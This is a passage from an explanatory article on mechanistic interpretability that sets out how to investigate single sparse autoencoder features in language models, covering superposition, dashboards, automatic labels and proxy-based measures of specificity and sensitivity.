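# Investigating individual sparse autoencoder features in depth

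## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what an investigation must show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components, called features, from a large learned set. Many features seem to stand for something a person can name, such as Arabic script, an error in computer code, or the Golden Gate Bridge. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations.

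An autoencoder for a large model can have millions of features. Most will never get more than an automatic label, a short description that another language model writes from examples of the feature's activity or effects. An in-depth investigation of a single feature tries to find out what makes it activate, what it does to the model's output, how earlier parts of the model produce it, and whether the first description holds up after attempts to disprove it.

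### The parts of a language model

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens into the current token's stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately, passing its stream through a row of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the simplest design, applies the ReLU function, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

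An activation vector is the list of numbers at one place in the model for one token. A direction in the space of these vectors is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. Computation before that place is upstream, and computation after it is downstream.

### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things, even though the neuron looks like the natural unit to study. One neuron in the vision network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

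The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each of a great many concepts its own direction. Because these directions are not exactly at right angles, the concepts interfere, so when one is present, others look slightly present too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a tiny network that had to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network learned to give the two most important ones a dimension each and drop the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.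 Rare features can share dimensions because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. The hypothesis requires far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) writes as a chain of inequalities.

The toy study described it as very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition may also not be the only reason a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training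 on prediction therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, although nothing is in superposition. The team had tried to build models whose neurons each had a single meaning from the start, and gave up partly for this reason. The alternative was to leave the model as it is and look for better units in its activations afterwards.

### The equations, with an example

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector *x* as a bias plus a weighted sum of directions:

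x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each *dᵢ* is the decoder direction of feature *i*, the vector that the feature contributes when it fires. Each *fᵢ(x)* is the feature activation, a number that is never negative and says how strongly the feature fires on this token. The encoder computes it from a weight vector *wᵢ* and a bias *cᵢ*:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, where x̂ is the reconstruction and the directions have length one:

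loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x) + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases with every unit of activation, so the autoencoder learns to represent each vector with few features. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the model's activations have two dimensions and the autoencoder has three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The biases are zero, the encoder weights equal the decoder directions, and λ is 0.1. For x = (2, 0), the three weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns them into activations of 2, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is exact, even though three features share two dimensions, and the loss is 0.2. If two concepts occur together, with x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87), the weighted sums are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The first feature's activation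 is then 1.5 instead of 2, and the squared error is about 0.75. The second feature's activation is 0 even though its concept is present, so an inactive feature does not always mean that its concept is absent.

The penalty also shrinks activations towards zero. In the example, for x = (2, 0), an activation of 1.95 would give a slightly lower loss than the correct value of 2. Later designs avoid this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to OpenAI's GPT-4. TopK has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations on each token, so a feature can be inactive merely because others were stronger. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) presents JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above. It penalises the number of active features instead of the size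 of their activations.

Real dictionaries have far more than three features. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features for most of their analysis. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used up to about 34 million features on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features did not capture the rest.

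*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes a feature, which is a number that the autoencoder computes, from a concept, which is a property that a text has or lacks. In everyday usage, people treat a feature as the concept it seems to represent. An interpretation is a hypothesis that a feature corresponds to a particular concept, and it needs evidence.

### Five claims about a feature

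Bricken and colleagues tried to establish five claims about each feature they examined closely. These features responded to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. They chose these because a program can recognise each one from its characters, and they acknowledge that most features don't respond to something so easy to recognise.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
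|---|---|---|
| Specificity | When the feature is active, the concept is usually present | Strong activations on text without the concept |
| Sensitivity | When the concept is present, the feature is usually active | Many instances of the concept on which the feature is silent |
| Fitting downstream effect | Changing the feature changes the output in a way that suits the interpretation | No change in the output, or a change unrelated to the concept |
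| Not a neuron | No single neuron already does the same job | A neuron whose activations closely follow the feature's |
| Recurrence | An autoencoder for another model contains a similar feature | No feature in the other model with similar activations |

An interpretation of a feature can have high specificity but low sensitivity, or the reverse. Gao and colleagues recall a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The interpretation "the word stop" has perfect specificity, because the word is there every time the unit fires, but poor sensitivity, because the unit does not fire on nearly all other uses of "stop". They also show the reverse with a description made of short token patterns. The feature was active 97% of the time when the description matched, but the description covered only 56% of the feature's activations.

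The Anthropic team put more weight on specificity, since a feature that fires only in one rare context cannot be polysemantic in the usual way. A gap in sensitivity is less damaging. For example, their Arabic feature does not fire on the prefix "al-", but a second Arabic feature fires exactly there. Such gaps become more likely in larger autoencoders, because broad features split into narrower ones. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, Templeton and colleagues cut the criteria to specificity and influence on behaviour, because they had found no scalable way to gather an unbiased sample of text about an abstract concept, and because a feature may stand for something narrower than its investigator has guessed. The resulting evidence supports the claim that a feature fires only on X well, but mostly leaves open whether it fires whenever X is present.

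Neither measure captures the feature's downstream effect. The autoencoder is trained on the model's activations and not on its output, so a feature could in principle track a pattern in the text that has no effect on what the model writes. An effect that fits the feature's activation pattern is good evidence because the training didn't push towards it. Investigators look for effects by ablation, which sets the feature's activation to zero, and by steering, which raises the activation or fixes it at a chosen value. A feature can also have an effect without a tidy activation pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites work that separates "input features", which mainly capture patterns in the text, from "output features", which have an intelligible effect on what the model writes. Choosing features by their activations alone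 can miss output features.

The fourth claim is more about whether the autoencoder was useful than whether the interpretation is true. If a neuron already responded only to Arabic script, "this feature responds to Arabic script" would still be true, but the autoencoder would have been unnecessary. The neuron that best matched the Arabic feature actually responded to a mixture of non-English languages. For 82% of a random sample of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. But a direction picked at random would also be distinct from every neuron, so being distinct doesn't show that a feature is meaningful.

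To test whether features recur across models, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random starting point. Its autoencoder contained an Arabic feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's. A feature that fails to recur may still be real, since one model may have learned something that another did not. A match, in turn, might reflect only the data, since both models were trained on the same text. As a control, the team shuffled the first model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting features fired on single tokens, while the others fired on arbitrary-looking bits of code or mathematical markup and could not be interpreted. Recurrence is therefore stronger evidence for a feature like Arabic script than for one that fires on a single token.

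In a newer control, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which the encoder or the decoder stayed frozen at random values. When the task was to predict a concept from five features at a time, the frozen versions trailed by only 3 to 8%. These are averages over whole autoencoders and refute no single case, but they make a good score much less convincing. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, object that feature studies assume that the autoencoder recovers the model's own units, that these units do not break down into smaller ones, and that no important unit is missing. The objection is fair to much of the field's language but a little unfair to the 2023 study, which was explicitly agnostic about whether models consist of features or features are only a convenient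 description after the fact.

### Correlates, detects, represents, uses

Four claims about a feature are easy to conflate: it correlates with X, it detects X, it represents X, and the model uses it for X. Each claim needs different evidence.

Correlation means only that the feature's activation and X occur together in some body of text. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, explains why this settles so little. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a scrap of texture, and the correlation gives no reason to prefer one of these over the others. Likewise, a feature that fires on Arabic script also correlates with non-English text in general and with the bytes that encode Arabic letters. An automatic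 label with a high score shows only correlation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classes it as evidence of association, because the label predicts when the feature will fire on new text but leaves the feature's causal role open.

A feature detects X if X itself makes it fire, rather than something that usually accompanies X. Testing this requires inputs that contain one without the other. Templeton and colleagues had a feature that fired on a misspelt variable name in a Python program. It also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages but not on misspellings in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. These tests only show what activates the feature, as the team acknowledged, and they ran separate steering experiments to learn whether it affected the model's behaviour.

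Researchers disagree about what "represents" means. In machine learning, any internal state may count as a representation. Philosophers usually require more, and Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns their requirements into three testable criteria: the activations carry information about X, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent X. An activation misrepresents X if the rest of the model treats the input as having a property that it lacks. Steering can cause this deliberately. With the code-error feature fixed at a high value, Claude 3 Sonnet responded to correct code with an error message. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third criterion. Other accounts drop the second and require only that the information be in a form that later components could use. Baker and colleagues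 don't choose among these notions, since different notions serve different research. An investigator who writes "represents" should therefore say which notion they mean.

On the weaker reading, a feature can represent X even if the model does not use it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports such a case in a network that reconstructs the direction of neutrinos. One feature reliably tracked a concept that passed the paper's validation tests. Setting it to zero raised the error in the reconstructed direction by 0.034 degrees, but removing unrelated features that fired equally often raised it by 0.024 degrees, so losing the concept made almost no difference.

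To show that a model uses a feature for X, an investigation must therefore intervene on the feature and compare the effect with those of similar interventions. Steering alone is not quite enough, because forcing a feature on where it is normally inactive shows only what effects it can have. Ablating it on ordinary text shows what it was doing there. Even a clear effect supports only a limited claim. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If replacing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, that shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against a new way of tricking the model. The effect may also vary with context. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and found that the resulting changes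 in the logits seldom shared a single direction.

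## Choosing a feature and forming a first hypothesis

All of these tests require a feature and a first guess about what it does. How an investigator found the feature also limits what the case study can show. Someone who looks through 500 features and writes up the clearest one has shown that a clear feature exists but has shown very little about the other 499.

### Four ways to find a feature

The simplest way to choose a feature is to browse. Neuronpedia, an open platform, has activations and labels for dozens of open models. Each feature has its own dashboard, and one button opens a feature at random. But a person who keeps pressing the button until something interesting appears no longer has a random sample, and will tend to choose features whose examples make sense at a glance. Published cases can have the same bias. Templeton and colleagues chose their first four features in Claude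 3 Sonnet because they were easy to interpret, and warned that the four did not represent the rest.

Searching the automatic labels is quicker. The platform can rank 50 million features and other vectors by how closely their labels match the meaning of a query. The search finds a feature only if its label is roughly right. For example, a search for "lies" will miss a feature that fires on lies but is labeled "dialogue". It will also rank features mislabeled "lies" near the top.

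An investigator who wants to explain a particular response can instead run the prompt through the model and list the features active on it. This avoids relying on labels, but hundreds of features can be active on a single token, so the order of the list matters. Ranking by activation favours features that fire strongly on almost any text. Other features may be listed because of something incidental, such as the prompt's punctuation. Running several rewordings of the prompt helps to filter these out.

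The fourth way is to compare two sets of texts and rank features by how differently they fire on each. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of AI agents that use external tools when they don't need to, ranked features by whether the model had called a tool. Researchers have looked for reasoning features in a similar way, and AI agents can now run such searches themselves, as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) showed in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. The ranking can mislead if the two sets also differ in an unintended way, such as length or topic. With 32,768 features and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 1,600 features would also seem, by chance, to distinguish two sets that did not really differ.

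Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to control for this. From an autoencoder of that size for Pythia-70M, a small open model, Enkhbayar took the 512 features with the highest average activation and looked for those connected with whether a film review was positive. Each feature got a "knockoff", an artificial variable that had the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with the reviews' ratings. Enkhbayar then gave a classifier both the features and their knockoffs, and counted a feature as a discovery only if its weight exceeded its knockoff's by a set margin. The test kept 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, or about 13. That guarantee depends on treating the activations as normally distributed, which is doubtful because they are never negative and often exactly zero. The test found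 no link between the other 383 features and sentiment, but that doesn't justify Enkhbayar's description of them as noise or spurious correlations. A feature that reliably detects Arabic script would also have failed this test.

Readers can discount these biases only if the write-up records the query, prompt or sets of texts used in the search, how many candidates the investigator looked at, and which ones they dropped and why. A set of reverse-engineering case studies from 2024 did this well. It traced five features of one- and two-layer models back to earlier parts of the model and explained each choice. Two were among the first frequently active features in index order, which is arbitrary. Two came from an audit of how closely each feature followed a single token, and the researchers picked the fifth largely at random. They also stated that they never abandoned a case after starting it,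 so readers know that no failures are missing.

### Reading a dashboard

Most dashboards follow the design that Bricken and colleagues published with their study. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to the site's pages, describes the usual panels.

| Panel | What it contains | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Usually an automatic label, sometimes with a score out of 100 | Treat it as a guess, and open the score to see how the test worked |
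| Activation statistics | How often the feature fires, and how strongly | If strong activations are rare, expect the top examples to be unusual |
| Positive and negative logits | The tokens that the feature most raises or lowers, according to its logit weights, a linear estimate | Compare them with the examples |
| Correlated neurons | The neurons whose activations most resemble the feature's | Check whether one of them already does the same job |
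| Activating examples | Passages with each token shaded by activation | Look for what the active tokens and the text before them have in common |
| Live test | A box for the user's own text | Try cases that the label says should fail |
| Lists and comments | Other users' collections and notes | Find out whether someone has studied the feature before |

Reading a feature's strongest examples alongside its logit weights can correct a wrong first impression. One feature in the 2024 case studies fired on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark. In most of its strongest examples, the next token was "django", the name of a web programming framework. The feature could not have been responding to "django", because the model had not yet processed that token. But "django" had the highest logit weight, which suggests that the feature helps predict it.

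The examples also depend on the text the dashboard's makers ran through the model. One Neuronpedia page, for a feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B, draws on 238,145 prompts from two collections of chatbot conversations and lists no activations. The feature may be dead, or it may respond to something people seldom discuss with chatbots. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that the share of features that never fire depends on the dataset and the passage length. When they ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B in passages of 256 tokens, an average of 15% of the features in a layer's 131,000-feature autoencoder never fired. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoders, the figure fell to 5%. With short passages from a dataset closer to the training data, it was 1%. An investigator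 should therefore note the dataset and passage length along with the feature's index.

The length of the displayed text also matters. Bricken and colleagues' dashboards show only four tokens on each side of the active one, so a reader cannot see a cause earlier in the text.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Most people begin with the examples on which a feature fires most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading these examples can be. They studied neurons, not autoencoder features, in BERT, a Google language model whose last layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They ranked sentences by one of these numbers, neuron 221. The top questions from the website Quora were about what various songs meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described people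 taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list on its own suggests a clear interpretation, but the three interpretations are unrelated.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, against 14% of the random sets. The figure for randomly chosen directions was 82%, so the result for neurons doesn't show that they are meaningful. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. The samples were small, with 25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets, but the gap between top examples and random sentences is far too large to be due to chance.

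This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so those furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a theme. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the theme changes with the dataset. A shared theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or direction stands for anything. The paper recommends checking every interpretation on several datasets.

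Sparse autoencoder features are inactive on most text, so a feature should fire weakly or not at all on a dataset that lacks its concept. This gives some protection against misreading the feature. But a list of its top ten examples will still be full if the feature fires on ten examples, even weakly, so the investigator should compare the activations in the list with the feature's highest known activation on any dataset.

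The top examples can also misrepresent a feature within a single dataset. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the Claude 3 Sonnet study, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because the feature also fires, more weakly, on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The critique estimates by eye from the published graph that the name fits less than 10% of the feature's activations.

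Bricken and colleagues partly defend naming features this way, arguing that larger activations have larger effects on the model's predictions. In their one-layer model this is close to a mathematical fact, because a feature's effect on the logits is almost proportional to its activation. For deeper models they have only a heuristic argument.

### Sampling from every activation interval

An activation interval is one of several equal bands between zero and a feature's maximum activation. Drawing the same number of examples from each band shows whether the interpretation still holds when the feature fires weakly. The choice of bands strongly affects what the investigator sees.

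Suppose a feature fires 900 times at about 0.5, on assorted landmarks, and 100 times at values spread evenly between 1 and 11, always on the Golden Gate Bridge. The top 20 examples are all about the bridge. If we divide the range from 0 to 11 into eleven equal intervals, the lowest contains 900 activations and each of the others contains 10, so drawing the same number of examples from each interval gives a sample that is ten elevenths about the bridge. Deciles, with 100 activations each, give nine groups of assorted landmarks and one of the bridge. If we weight activations by their strength, the bridge accounts for 57% of the total (600 out of 1,050).

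None of these pictures is wrong, but a reader needs to know which one they are looking at. The critique of the Claude study suggests printing beside each interval the share of activations it contains.

Bricken and colleagues used 11 equal intervals for a blinded survey of their one-layer model. They had noticed that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only their top examples. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He first formed an interpretation from the examples in all the intervals and the highest logits. He then gave up to 3 points for his confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the logits fitted it and 3 for how specific it was. He could add a bonus point if some logits did not fit but had clearly smaller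 effects than the rest. The maximum total was 14, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis. Intervals of stronger activation fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones. The survey left out 460 of the 4,096 features, which never fired or fired on fewer than one example in a million, and it relied on a single annotator from the team, but a gap of 12 points is hard to attribute to one person's taste. If most features allow a confident and specific interpretation, then finding one for a single feature is normal and is little evidence that the interpretation is correct.

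### Automatic labels and their scores

Human scoring is too slow for a large autoencoder. The standard procedure for making and scoring automatic labels comes from OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2 neurons. One model reads examples of a unit's activity and writes a description. Then a model given only the description predicts the unit's activity on new text.

Bricken and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 2 up to 49 examples for each feature and asked it to describe the feature. The examples came from every activation interval, with more from the top, and included random text and cases where the tokens that most activate the feature appeared in other contexts. In a separate conversation, Claude received the description and 60 new examples of nine tokens each, and predicted an activation from 0 to 9 for each of the 540 tokens. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and true activations.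 Features scored clearly higher than neurons. In a second test, Claude used the description to judge whether a feature would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Features from the control with shuffled weights had a higher median score on the activation test than those from the trained model, because many of them respond to a single token and are easy to describe and predict. On the logit test, the control's features did no better than chance. A high activation score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything interesting.

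Paulo and colleagues made the procedure cheap enough for millions of features. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to label each feature from 40 examples of 32 tokens each, for about $200 per million features. They then compared several ways of scoring the labels, using people's ratings of 81 labels as a benchmark.

| Score | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
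|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Picks out the passages that activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the highlighted tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Predicts the passage with and without the label | not estimated | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Matches the label to passages by similarity of meaning | about $50 | 0.32 |

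Disagreement between the scores can show what a label is missing. In the study, the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a highlighted "is" fits it, but 0.43 on detection, because almost any passage contains such a verb. The label described the right kind of token but left out the context. Detection can also be too easy. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of text, so a random passage seldom contains the feature's usual token. A label can then score well even if the test hasn't checked whether the feature fires on that token everywhere or only in certain contexts.

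The examples given to the labelling model matter as much as the score. For one feature, the top-activating examples produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activations produced a broader label that also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, which raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top examples produced a clear label about food that scored 0.89, while examples from the whole range produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. It is worth generating both labels and comparing them.

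Many labels online are based only on the top end of a feature's activation range. The method on Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page uses the 24 tokens around a maximum activation and the ten highest logits. Labelling models can also produce different labels from the same evidence. For one feature in Gemma 2 2B, whose top example described a study population as "non-consecutively included", one model wrote "con" and another wrote "science/tech". In a worse case, Neuronpedia stored a model's unfinished working notes as the label. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free wording with a structured notation, which was as accurate as ordinary labels and more consistent.

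### What surveys and single cases contribute to each other

An investigator can judge a label's score by comparing it with scores from a survey of many labels. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Randomly assigned labels scored 0.51 on both, and labels for an untrained autoencoder scored about 0.55. A detection score of 0.75 is therefore well above chance but ordinary. The untrained autoencoder is a weaker control than Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model because it has not learned the single-token features that made the shuffled model score so well.

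Researchers can also use a survey to pick features for closer study, but picking those with the highest scores can exclude output features. Paulo and colleagues describe one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. When the team instead scored labels by how well they described the effects of steering, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on average than those with high ones. A low score may therefore mean that the label describes what activates the feature when it should describe how the feature affects the model's output.

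Studying one feature closely can reveal errors that a survey cannot. The bracket-and-quotation-mark feature from the 2024 case studies seemed to have a single meaning. The researchers worked backwards through the model's weights and discovered that it also fired on ह, a character used in Hindi. The top examples gave no reason to test that character. A survey could then test how many other features have similar exceptions.

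A first hypothesis should be specific enough to allow such surprises. "Buffers" is too loose because the feature's two labels leave at least two possibilities open. The feature might respond to the spelling "buff", which would explain Buffy, or to the idea of a protective gap, which would explain why the broader label also mentions zones and cushions. It might also respond to both. Sentences about moats and buffets would help distinguish these possibilities.

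## Measuring specificity and sensitivity

An investigator with a specific hypothesis about which concept a feature represents can measure how often the concept is present when the feature is active (specificity) and how often the feature is active when the concept is present (sensitivity). Both measurements require a way to decide whether a text contains the concept without looking at the feature, because otherwise the test is circular.

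### Scoring text with a proxy

A proxy is a computable score for whether a text contains the concept. Bricken and colleagues built one for each of the four features they studied most closely, starting from definitions that a program can apply. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, puts Arabic and Hebrew letters in their own blocks, so a program can recognise either script from the numbers. The team treated DNA as a random string of the letters A, C, G and T, and base64 as a random string of letters, digits, plus signs and slashes.

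The score of a string *s* is a log-likelihood ratio:

score(s) = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

P(s) is the probability of the string in the full training data, which the team estimated by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. P(s | context) is its probability in text of the hypothesised kind. In the base64 model, each of the 64 permitted characters has probability 1/64 and any other character has probability 10⁻¹⁰. In the DNA model, each of the four letters has probability 1/4. A positive score means the string is more probable in the hypothesised kind of text than in the data overall. The team chose a logarithmic score because they expected a feature's activations to track one, since features add to the logits, which are also logarithmic.

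Suppose one token in 100,000 is "CAT". Random DNA would produce those three letters with a probability of 1/64, so the ratio is about 1,560 and its natural logarithm is 7.4. The "CAT" in "CAT scan" would therefore score as DNA. To avoid such errors, the team scored DNA on groups of at least two tokens.

Arabic text is not a random string of letters, so the team reached its score by Bayes' rule:

P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic)

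Dividing by P(s) leaves P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). The team set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character belongs to an Arabic block and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. If P(Arabic) is 0.13%, the share of Arabic tokens in the training data, a wholly Arabic string scores 6.6 and any other string scores −16.4. The score therefore takes one of two values, except for tokens that hold only part of a character. For these, the team sampled the token's occurrences and used the fraction that came from Arabic text as P(Arabic | s).

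A feature's activation on a token can also depend on the tokens before it, so the team gave each token the highest score of any string of one or more tokens that ends there. They then drew a histogram of the feature's activations and coloured each bar by the scores of the tokens in it. The colours show how specific the feature is at each level of activation.

### The Arabic feature

The Arabic feature fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, so the hypothesis is that it responds to Arabic script rather than the Arabic language. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Arabic script is about 620 times as common among those tokens as in the data overall (0.81 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 623). A feature that fired only on Arabic script would have the highest possible ratio, about 770.

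The share of activations on Arabic script rises with activation strength, from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where the activation is above 5. Even the weakest activations are far from random, since 25% is about 190 times the base rate, but most of them are on something other than Arabic script.

None of these figures measures sensitivity. Suppose we run the model on 10 million tokens, 13,000 of which are in Arabic script. The three features below are invented, and each is either on or off.

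| Tokens on which the feature fires | Of these, in Arabic script | Specificity | Sensitivity | Correlation with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 810 | 81% | 6% | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 8,100 | 81% | 62% | 0.71 |
| 16,000 | 12,960 | 81% | almost 100% | 0.90 |

All three have the same specificity and the same 620-fold enrichment. The first misses 94% of the Arabic tokens and the third misses almost none. What differs is how often they fire:

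sensitivity = specificity × (share of tokens on which the feature fires) / (share of tokens with the concept)

An investigator who reports specificity should therefore also report how often the feature fires and how common the concept is, so that readers can work out the sensitivity.

Bricken and colleagues captured both kinds of error in one number, the correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy over 40 million tokens, which was 0.74 for the Arabic feature. For an on-off feature and a rare concept, the correlation is roughly the square root of the product of specificity and sensitivity, so a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This is only a rough guide because the real feature's activations vary in strength, which also affects the correlation.

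The Arabic feature tends to miss certain tokens, such as the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), which a second Arabic feature covers. It also misses parts of characters. For example, the model's vocabulary has no single token for the letter ث and represents it as two. The feature typically fires only on the second, while a third feature fires on the first. This division makes sense for predicting text, because only a second half can follow the first half of a letter, whereas many things can follow a complete letter. Listing the other features active on the missed tokens will show whether the autoencoder fails to represent the concept there or represents it with another feature.

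*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) examines a simpler case. The concept was a single token, the apostrophe, so the proxy was only a count of which tokens activated the feature at each activation level. Nearly all were apostrophes, especially at the higher levels, but the feature did not fire on every apostrophe. Removing the feature lowered the prediction of "s" more than that of any other token, so the true concept may be narrower, something like an apostrophe that an "s" is likely to follow. The feature's sensitivity to that concept could be much higher than its sensitivity to apostrophes in general.

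### Telling a bad feature from a bad proxy

Among the other three features, the correlation with the proxy was slightly higher for DNA (0.80) and lower for Hebrew (0.55) and base64 (0.38). Ranking the features by these numbers would be misleading, because a low correlation can mean that either the feature or the proxy does not match the concept. Reading the cases where the feature and proxy disagree is the way to find out which.

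For the DNA feature, Bricken and colleagues took random examples at four levels of activation, including zero, and sorted them by whether the proxy classified them as DNA. In all but two of the disagreements, the feature fired on real DNA that the proxy had rejected. For example, the proxy rejects "TGG AGT" because it allows only the four DNA letters and no spaces. In one of the two exceptions, the feature fired on part of the notation 5'-, which scientists write at the start of a sequence. That notation isn't DNA, but DNA should come next, and switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting it. In the other exception, the proxy was right and the feature did not fire, but it began to fire on the next token. The DNA feature is therefore probably better than 0.80 suggests.

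The base64 proxy, by contrast, accepts too much. Hexadecimal strings (numbers written in base 16) contain only the digits and the letters A to F. These are all base64 characters, and the strings look nothing like ordinary text, so the proxy gives them a high score. But the autoencoder has a separate feature for hexadecimal, and the base64 feature does not fire on these strings. The proxy fails here because it compares base64 only with text in general. For a string of eight hexadecimal characters, a model of random hexadecimal would give a probability 4⁸, or about 65,000, times as high as the base64 model does. Comparing the two would have removed most of these false matches. However, the feature also misses some real base64, since it does not fire on single digits within base64 text.

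The Hebrew feature matches its proxy imperfectly because of flaws in both. Some of the feature's strong activations are on spaces and punctuation, which the proxy counts as non-Hebrew because many languages share them. The feature also fires weakly on other scripts, which is a true loss of specificity. It may lose sensitivity because another feature fires on the token that begins most Hebrew letters.

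An investigator who attributes every disagreement to errors in the proxy will never find a bad feature. It is safer to correct the proxy, for instance by allowing spaces in DNA sequences or counting a comma between two Hebrew words as Hebrew, and then measure the correlation again on new text. If the feature is good, the correlation should rise.

### What weak activations mean

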